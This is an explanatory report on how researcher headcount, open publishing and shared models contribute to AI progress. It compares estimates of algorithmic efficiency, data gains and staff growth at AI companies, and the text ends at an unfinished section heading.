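# How much researchers, open publishing and shared code contribute to AI progress

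## What feeds AI progress, and how ideas differ from other inputs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for three broad reasons: developers train them with more computing power, train them on more or better data, and find better methods of building them. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts these numbers to make the network better at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this process uses. Data is the text, code or images the network learns from. Methods are everything else, including the network's layout (its architecture) and the procedure that adjusts the weights.

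People contribute to all three, but most directly to methods, since a new method starts as somebody's idea. How fast people find new ideas may depend on how many are looking and how much they can learn from one another's papers, programs and finished models.

The three sources are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the standard measurements compare how much compute older and newer models needed for the same result. Cleaner training text reduces the compute needed, and so does a better architecture.

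### Counting methods in units of computing power

Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 chips running for 100 days to train a model that reaches a certain test score. Someone then finds a method that reaches the same score on the same chips in 50 days. For this purpose, the method is worth as much as a second set of 1,000 chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency (A) as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles A.

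Effective compute is A multiplied by physical training compute. If the laboratory adopts the new method and also buys another 1,000 chips, it doubles both terms and quadruples its effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the same arithmetic in a forecasting survey, with a more precise definition. It asks how much more compute developers limited to the algorithms of an earlier date would have needed to match a later model, if they had about three months to adapt those algorithms to the bigger budget. For models so far apart that no single test suits both, METR defines "matching" by how an imaginary panel of experts would judge their relative economic value.

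*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that effective compute for language models had grown about 22-billion-fold since 2014, and that physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth.

That split assumes a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A laboratory that keeps buying chips will therefore get more and more out of an idea it already has, and the extra gain will look like new progress in methods.

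(The phrase "effective compute" has a second use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to the research work that AI systems supply when they run on a given stock of chips. Here it always means A times training compute.)

### Rival and non-rival goods

A method and a stack of chips may be worth the same to the laboratory that owns them, but they differ greatly in how useful they can be to everyone else. The standard account of this difference comes from the economist Paul Romer, who classified goods by two properties in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990).

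The first is rivalry. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Chips are rival, since a chip running one laboratory's experiment cannot run a competitor's at the same time. A researcher's time is also rival. Romer's example is the ability to add. The person who has it cannot be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design is non-rival. Once it exists, any number of people can use it in any number of places, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

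Romer illustrates the consequence with a maker of disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers produces it. To double output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a new design. If it also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, and the engineers designed a 30-megabyte drive, the total storage produced would triple. Methods of training AI systems work in the same way. A trick that halves the compute needed for training does so on every run by everyone who knows it, and it is worth more when there are more chips to use it on.

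The second property is excludability, the owner's ability to keep others from using the good. Romer points out that this depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. The owner of a computer program can exclude others through copyright or encryption. An AI company can keep a training method inside the firm, or let customers query a model without letting them download it. A method kept secret is still non-rival, because others could use it without leaving the company with less of it.

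The owner of an idea can often exclude others from only some of its uses. In Romer's model, the inventor of a patented widget can stop others from making widgets but not from reading the patent and learning something that helps with a different product. When research benefits other researchers who did not pay for it, economists call the benefit a knowledge spillover.

### Headcount and openness as separate levers

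Romer uses these properties to model how fast new ideas appear. In his model, a researcher's output of new designs equals a productivity constant multiplied by the researcher's skill and by the share of existing knowledge they can access. Adding researchers therefore increases the number of searches for ideas, and openness gives each researcher more knowledge to build on.

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers are split evenly among ten laboratories, and each laboratory has discovered a different tenth of what the field knows. If the laboratories publish everything, every researcher can use all of that knowledge. If they publish nothing, each researcher can use only a tenth of it, and by Romer's rule the field produces a tenth as many new ideas. Dismissing 900 of the researchers would reduce output by the same amount if the laboratories still published everything.

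The example is deliberately extreme. Real laboratories share textbooks, university training and a long public literature, so secrecy today closes off only newer knowledge. Laboratories that keep secrets will also rediscover some of one another's results, which reduces the loss of access but wastes effort. Romer chose strict proportionality largely because it made the model easier to analyze. He also assumed that every researcher has free access to everything already known, and set aside other arrangements for secrecy and property rights. His model therefore shows where openness matters but doesn't estimate how much secrecy slows progress.

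Openness seems a cheaper way to speed up progress than hiring, because another researcher needs another salary while another reader of an existing paper costs almost nothing. But complete openness could in principle reduce the number of researchers. Romer also argues that much technological change comes from firms that expect to profit from it, and a firm that can keep none of the benefit of its discoveries has little reason to pay for them. The strength of this effect in AI is an empirical question, and it will differ between a company that sells access to its models and a university group funded by public grants.

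### What a laboratory can release

"Openness" covers several different things, which a laboratory can release or withhold one at a time.

A paper describes an idea and reports results. Readers who want to use the idea have to rebuild it, and whether they succeed depends on how much detail the paper gives. Code puts the idea into working programs that prepare the data, train the model, test it or run it. Weights are the numbers that come out of training. Anyone who has them, along with the architecture they fit, can run the model, examine its inner workings or adapt it with further training (fine-tuning) without paying for the original training run. Sharing weights therefore passes on the product of a great deal of computing power, which a paper cannot do. Developers can learn little from them about how to make the next model, though, and the training data and the code that processed it are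 often more useful for that.

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) treats weights as data, for which ordinary open-source software licences are a poor fit. It recommends that developers distribute weights and architecture separately, so that others can study or reuse either one alone. The framework sorts releases into three classes, which Generative AI Commons, the community group that promotes it, sets out along with the uses each class permits:

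- An open model comes with final weights and documents such as a technical report and evaluation results. Outsiders can build products on it and fine-tune it.
- Open tooling adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, which lets outsiders understand the training process and check the developer's benchmark claims.
- Open science adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training. At this point other researchers can reproduce a similar model.

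The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, likewise lists data, code and model parameters as separate components with their own terms. The separation matters when estimating what sharing contributes, because a company that publishes parameters but no data helps people who study or adapt models far more than people who want to train a better one from scratch.

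### Two kinds of elasticity

Economists usually measure an input's contribution by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of discovery with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries. If the elasticity stays constant over larger changes, doubling the number of researchers yields about 41% more discoveries and halving it yields about 29% fewer.

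The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain it through prices. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 5% more compute per researcher, then σ is 0.5. Values below 1 mean the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Values above 1 mean they are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could make up much of the difference by choosing its experiments more carefully.

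An elasticity of substitution of zero describes inputs that only work in fixed proportions, like aeroplanes and pilots. If a laboratory's inputs worked this way and it had exactly enough of each, losing half its researchers would halve its output, but doubling them would add nothing. So we can't automatically infer the effect of doubling the number of researchers from the effect of halving it.

### The counterfactual question

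With these terms, the question can be stated precisely as two counterfactuals. How much would AI progress have slowed over a given period if there had been half as many researchers of the same quality, with the same total computing power and the same access to one another's work? And how much would it have slowed with the same researchers and computing power if no laboratory had been able to see any other's papers, code, weights or data?

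AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine learning researchers the first of these questions almost word for word. It asked them to imagine that there had been half as many researchers over the previous decade, for instance 500 instead of 1,000. The median answer was that AI capabilities would have progressed 25% less, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4. Respondents gave larger figures for some other inputs: 60% if the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, 50% for half the effort on training datasets, 50% for half the progress in algorithms, and 35% for half the funding.

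These figures can add up to 220% because the inputs overlap and depend on each other. Funding pays for researchers, researchers produce algorithms, and when inputs work together, losing one reduces what the others can achieve. Respondents seem to believe that half the researchers would have found well over half of the ideas, since the figure is 25% for researchers and 50% for algorithms. However, each respondent saw only a random subset of the questions, so the two medians may not reflect the same people's views.

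These numbers are weak evidence. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 repeat of the survey, in which falling computing costs again came first, and researcher effort and algorithms last. But answers varied widely, and so many were exactly 0% or 100% that the survey team suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question.

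The obvious alternative is to look at the record, and here the difficulty is that everything grew together. Cunningham and colleagues gather estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. In their own rough calculation they take staff, the compute used for experiments and algorithmic efficiency all to triple each year. Three quite different accounts fit those figures equally well:

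- Researchers do all the work, and the extra experiments contribute nothing. Had staff numbers stood still for a year while compute tripled, efficiency would not have improved.
- Experiments do all the work. With staff numbers frozen, efficiency would still have tripled.
- Each has an elasticity of 0.5. Efficiency would have risen by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of three.

More years of data do not help if the inputs keep changing together. Publishing habits and the supply of downloadable models have changed over the same years, so a trend cannot isolate the effect of openness either. Inputs improve models, but better models also attract investment that pays for more staff and chips. Whitfill and Wu, who studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, acknowledge both problems in their estimates. Much of the variation in their data comes from companies scaling up training compute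 over time, and companies choose their staff and compute together.

The effects of different inputs are easier to separate when one input changes and the rest do not. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the various combinations. Changing only the datasets gave a 12-fold saving in compute over the period, while changing only the recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. A graph of each year's typical model would have shown only the combined gain. The training runs were very small, and the paper suggests that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

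Nobody can rerun those six years with half the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could assign staff and experimental compute to teams at random, which would be expensive, or run such a trial with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements. The answers would still be opinions, though from people whose job involves making this trade-off.

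Evidence on how much openness contributes to AI progress has to come from events that opened or closed access to knowledge for a whole field while leaving the number of researchers roughly unchanged. A trial inside a single company could not settle the question, because the benefit of a published idea goes largely to people who work elsewhere.

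## How algorithmic progress is measured, and how much of it is new ideas

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years, because they can't measure it directly from a finished model. Their estimates depend a good deal on how they make the comparison.

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute developers needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. But the result depends on the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods appear to save little. An early model may be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, in which case nearly all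 the progress is attributed to newer methods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, showed that the choice of target alone could change the estimated rate of progress by about a factor of ten.

### Crediting algorithms with the remainder

Erdil and Besiroglu instead estimated statistically how much of the improvement across a large set of models came from more compute and more data, and attributed the rest (the residual) to algorithms.

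The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. For language models the usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this form in 2022:

L = E + a/N<sup>p</sup> + b/D<sup>q</sup>

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

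With the constants Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should have a loss of about 2.58. Suppose that 16 months later another lab trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens and gets 2.41. Size and data can't explain the difference, because neither changed. Under the original equation, a loss of 2.41 would have required twice the parameters and twice the tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the newer model performs as if it had used four times the compute. The residual method counts that factor of four as algorithmic progress. A fourfold gain in 16 months means the required compute halved every eight months.

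A real analysis does this for many models at once. The analyst assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token worth a constant percentage more every year, and finds the percentages that best fit the recorded losses. The two savings multiply, so if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the tokens needed every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed every eight months.

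For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered results for more than 400 models, 231 of which had all the information required by the equation. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In the published version, the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain per year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold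 to 1.5-fold gain per year.

Another problem is that the residual includes anything that improved over time other than the number of parameters and tokens. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text. Researchers may also have adopted more favourable test settings over the years. The estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in the dataset directly shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

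The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption could bias the estimate, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Testing the innovations themselves

A residual gives total algorithmic progress without identifying the ideas behind it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to add up the total from its parts by training old and new designs and comparing them. Their study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, covers innovations in language-model training up to 2023.

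They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. Starting from a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they swapped in alternatives one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The best single improvement, a change to how the network rescales its internal signals, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.9. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) reduced it by a factor of 1.7, a newer way of representing word order by 1.4, and a newer activation function, which transforms signals inside the network, by 1.2. Changing the schedule for the size of the weight adjustments made less than a 5% difference.

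These gains also overlap. If the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, are multiplied, the modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM at this scale. The measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the experiment would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

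They then trained families of models at different sizes. One family consisted of modern Transformers, and another had four components returned to older versions to resemble the Transformers of 2017. The two improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased, so the four newer components saved about the same small proportion of compute at every scale. LSTMs improved more slowly than either family, so the Transformer's advantage over them grows with scale. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2017 puts that advantage at a factor of 77.

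The other large gain they identified came from a better rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules give similar results around the scales that Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute as models grow.

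At a typical 2023 budget for notable models, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that:

- the move from LSTMs to Transformers saved a factor of 352;
- the better balance between size and text saved a factor of 3.7;
- everything else they included saved a factor of 2.6.

Together, the factors come to about 3,360-fold. Because they multiply, the researchers calculate each factor's share on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88% of the total.

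The exact total is uncertain because it relies on extending the LSTM trend to budgets roughly 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000. The two large innovations still account for most of the total across that range. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning, since few people have studied how to train them at large sizes.

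### One idea that counts as progress every year

A single gain of this kind can look like a series of discoveries, because it grows as training runs get larger. Suppose a new architecture needs half as much compute as the old one to match a training run of 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and a twentieth as much to match a run of 10<sup>22</sup>, with its advantage growing smoothly in between. Laboratories adopt it in the first year and make no further discoveries, but they make their training runs ten times larger every year.

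In successive years, the new architecture is 2, 3.6, 6.3, 11 and 20 times as efficient as the old one. An analyst would record efficiency growth of 78% a year, even though all the research took place before the first measurement. If the laboratories had kept their runs at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the analyst would have recorded one doubling and no further growth.

The measured rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. They assume it halves the compute an ordinary Transformer needs, at any scale. For a series of ever larger models with this design, measured efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve after the first halving relative to ordinary Transformers.

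In August 2026 Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimated the difference, using a larger total from an earlier version of the study. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency relative to LSTMs doubled about every 7 months. At a constant 10<sup>18</sup> operations it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would still have come from the Transformer. Forethought also cites one paper that found mixture-of-experts designs reduced the compute needed 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and another that found a 20-fold reduction at 10<sup>20</sup>, with the savings growing with scale in both cases. If these findings are right, even more of the measured progress depends on buying chips than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

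### Better data and hidden compute

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets, which may be their biggest omission. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have mostly been improving training data. Ho finds this plausible, partly because model designs haven't changed enough to explain the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but their algorithms don't look very different.

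Their training text differs much more. According to Epoch AI, developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions of dollars.

Some of these gains come from compute that analysts don't count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out what went into the larger one, so the result looks like a gain in efficiency.

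*Pretraining progress is mostly data* provides the most direct evidence for the importance of data. In its September 2026 experiment, newer datasets saved about three times as much compute as newer model recipes. The two gains were largely independent, so a better dataset helped an old recipe about as much as it helped a new one. However, most of the datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed stock of text can only bring limited gains, and the experiment did not cover synthetic data or text written by experts. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small scale but becomes harmful once there is enough compute.

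Ho isn't fully convinced by the better-data explanation either, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But he notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scaling up old ideas does. He concludes that better data and scaling both matter, but that either one may not be enough to explain the measured progress.

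### Estimates from prices, and the range of yearly rates

Training compute is often secret, but the prices for using models are public. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running standard tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. The cost of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

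Some of this came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

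That figure applies only to models that offered the best value when they appeared. When the researchers included every open-weight model on the same test, they found no algorithmic gain, and their central estimate was a slight rise in cost. They suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for things like speed, or for abilities the test doesn't cover. The estimate also concerns the cost of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against finding the similarity between this estimate and those for training reassuring, and attributes most of the reduction in running costs to distillation.

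Other recent estimates for training are higher. Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he warns that the guess could easily change. It tries to include the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from general text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on AI governance, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold.

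In the October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to running costs, and gets about 2.5-fold. The lowest of the four, about 9% a year, is the part of Gundlach's total that doesn't depend on scale.

| Source | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Residual, image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
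| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Residual, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (slope difference varied by a quarter) |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running the best-value open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
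| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, all training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |

The controlled experiments give the lowest figures. They better isolate the effect of algorithms, but they use small models and leave out many innovations. Estimates based on released models cover more of what developers actually do, but they also include gains from hidden compute, better data and training aimed at the tests. Any single "rate of algorithmic progress" is therefore a somewhat doubtful basis for further conclusions.

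### How much credit researchers deserve

Economists who estimate the returns to research compare yearly rates like these with the growth in research effort. If the gains come largely from scaling up a few old ideas, that comparison attributes to today's researchers gains that came from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at a fixed 10<sup>16</sup> operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. The remaining factor of nearly 170 appeared because companies used the innovations in larger training runs, so hiring more researchers in 2023 could not have produced it.

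Spending on data causes a similar problem. When a company buys better training examples from contractors, its models improve, but a count of its research staff doesn't include the people who produced them.

Algorithms may explain little of the improvement in frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by all developers from advantages particular to one company. In its data, the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of about 7.5, or 11 in an alternative estimate. Better methods mattered much more for small models that reach a given score with little compute.

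But all of these ideas took work to develop. Somebody had to invent the Transformer, and many others had to learn how to train it well. Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because his team used small models and left some parameters out of the count, which only further research revealed. Gundlach and colleagues note that the field took many years to work out the best way to scale Transformers. When a few discoveries matter this much, most researchers will contribute only small gains, but a smaller field might have waited longer for the large ones.

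The residual method also undercounts some research. As models grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and connections between chips become too slow. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that the main achievement of model research was removing such obstacles so that developers could use more compute. The standard accounts credit the resulting gains to compute. Improving data also takes research, such as training a classifier to predict which web pages will improve a model.

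However, larger compute budgets may make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built version might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 of a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss it. At small scale, the same idea could look like a modest improvement or none. Some of what looks like good scientific judgement may therefore come from having enough compute to see the difference.

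Most of this evidence concerns the first stage of training, but much recent progress came from later stages. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times as much training compute. Millidge sees signs that new algorithms have begun to matter more again, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. He adds that reinforcement learning started to work partly because models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks beforehand. Forethought suspects that these gains also grow with scale, but nobody has yet measured how they change with compute as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

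## Counting AI researchers: numbers, talent and duplicated work

To estimate what researchers contribute, economists need to know how fast research effort (R) has grown. Most measure it by counting people, usually the staff of the few companies that build the most capable models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year. It relies on an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and another, based on Epoch AI's data, that staff at the leading laboratories have grown 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual staff growth of 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind, which started out much larger.

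The best recent headcount figures are for Anthropic. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2023 that the company had grown from 85 to 300 people that year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) says the company's stock market filing shows about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount has therefore grown roughly threefold a year since the start of 2023, and 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024.

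These counts are not quite comparable. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built from company statements and press reports, is meant to count full-time, permanent staff. For Google it covers only the main AI division, so it may miss the kinds of support staff that are included in OpenAI's total. Companies also outsource different amounts of work, and the database leaves out part-time data contractors.

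### Staff who don't do research

The larger problem is that many employees of an AI company do no research. In March 2026, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, according to Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026). Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, 400 of them researchers, and hires another 1,000 people, of whom 12% are researchers. Its total staff doubles, but the number of researchers rises only 30%, to 520. Using total staff to measure research effort would overstate its growth, and so understate what each researcher achieves.

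Vacancies are only a rough guide, though, since one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. The error looks smaller in Anthropic's own figures. According to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company's workforce report shows that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees. If those shares applied at the two dates in the filing, technical staff grew 5.2-fold while total staff grew 5.6-fold. However, "technical" includes engineers who build products, and the company doesn't say how many of them work on improving models.

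Rapid growth also means that most employees are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates median tenure at Anthropic at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Growth alone would produce a similar figure, because a company growing 2.7-fold a year doubles its staff in about eight and a half months, and half of them will have joined within that time even if nobody leaves. New employees need time to learn the company's code and methods, and experienced colleagues have to teach them.

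A count of people also leaves out the work that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) now do for them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees were directing agents that worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. An agent's hour is hardly equivalent to a person's, and the study found that human attention had become the bottleneck. But if agents do some of the research, growth in headcount understates growth in research effort, whereas counting salespeople overstates it.

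Spending might be a better measure than headcount, since it puts people, agents and experiments in the same units. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents that do research. Anthropic's filing reports $3.2 billion for personnel and $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but not how much of either went to research.

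### Counting papers, authors and countries

Company headcounts exclude universities, start-ups and independent programmers, although the large laboratories use their published work. Counting publications includes these groups and gives a very different result. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9% a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,000 in 2025, or roughly 18% a year.

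Research effort grew by 9%, 18% or 140% a year, depending on what one counts, and the choice greatly affects any estimate of the returns to that effort. The high figure is closer to the truth if AI methods come mostly from a few companies, while the lower two are closer if those companies mainly refine ideas from a much wider field.

Publication counts also have flaws. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, lets analysts count authors as well as papers, but it has to infer from names and affiliations which papers belong to the same person. Many people who write "AI papers" are doctors or engineers applying existing methods to their own subjects. Laboratories that keep their results secret drop out of the count even while they are hiring. Counts of conference submissions include rejected papers, which researchers often send to the next conference, where they are counted again. AI has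 also made papers easier to write, which increases submissions.

National counts depend heavily on the definition of a country's researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS in 2022 and found that 47% of the top fifth had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but more of them worked in the United States than in any other country. These figures cover only a selected elite, so they are better evidence of where talented people move than of how much research effort the world supplies.

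### First-year students and Alec Radford

All these series rest on the assumption that researchers are equal, or at least that the mix of abilities stays the same as the field grows. The standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, makes the stronger assumption that research effort is a single quantity. In this model, a brilliant researcher may contribute more effort than an average one, but enough average researchers can always supply the same total.

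*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tests this assumption on Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If Radford is worth 1,000 units and a first-year computer science student is worth one, then 1,001 students should do better AI research than Radford. Karthik Tadepalli, who wrote the paper, finds this implausible. Most students couldn't do some of the work, so adding more of them would not help.

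Large numbers of researchers can sometimes make up for low ability. If 10,000 students working independently each had a one in 10,000 chance of proposing a valuable new design, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. But somebody would have to find that design among 10,000 proposals, and testing them would take a lot of computing power. Having more people helps most when ideas take few resources to check, and much of a good researcher's value may lie in knowing which experiments are not worth running.

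Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that depend on one another. Adding workers helps with the tasks they can do, but overall progress is still limited by the tasks they can't. This only partly solves the problem, as he acknowledges, because within each task his model still lets quantity replace quality. The model also treats human researchers as identical, and he estimates research effort from ordinary laboratory headcount.

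Headcount is a less reliable guide to growth because the mix of people has changed. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff between early 2025 and 2026, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to 凤凰网, so the average hire has more experience than before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for selective hiring in November 2024, saying "Talent density beats talent mass," according to Contrary Research. The company has since grown more than fivefold, so it evidently wants a large staff too.

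### Few discoverers, many searchers

Scientific output is very unevenly distributed. Alfred Lotka found in 1926, using indexes of chemistry and physics, that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n<sup>2</sup>. Under that rule, about 60% of authors publish only one paper, and for every 100 authors with one paper there is one with ten. Important results are probably even more concentrated; the Transformer, for example, came from a paper with eight authors.

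Research output can be concentrated among a few people because of luck as well as talent, so the concentration doesn't show that most researchers hardly matter. If many competent groups each had a small chance of finding something like the Transformer, doubling the number of groups would have roughly halved the expected wait, even though one group would have received all the credit. More groups would have made little difference if only a handful of people could have found it. The distribution of output looks much the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

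"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, who built on other people's work, including earlier uses of the attention mechanism at the centre of their design. Paper counts don't measure how much harder their task would have been without that earlier work.

### What pay reveals

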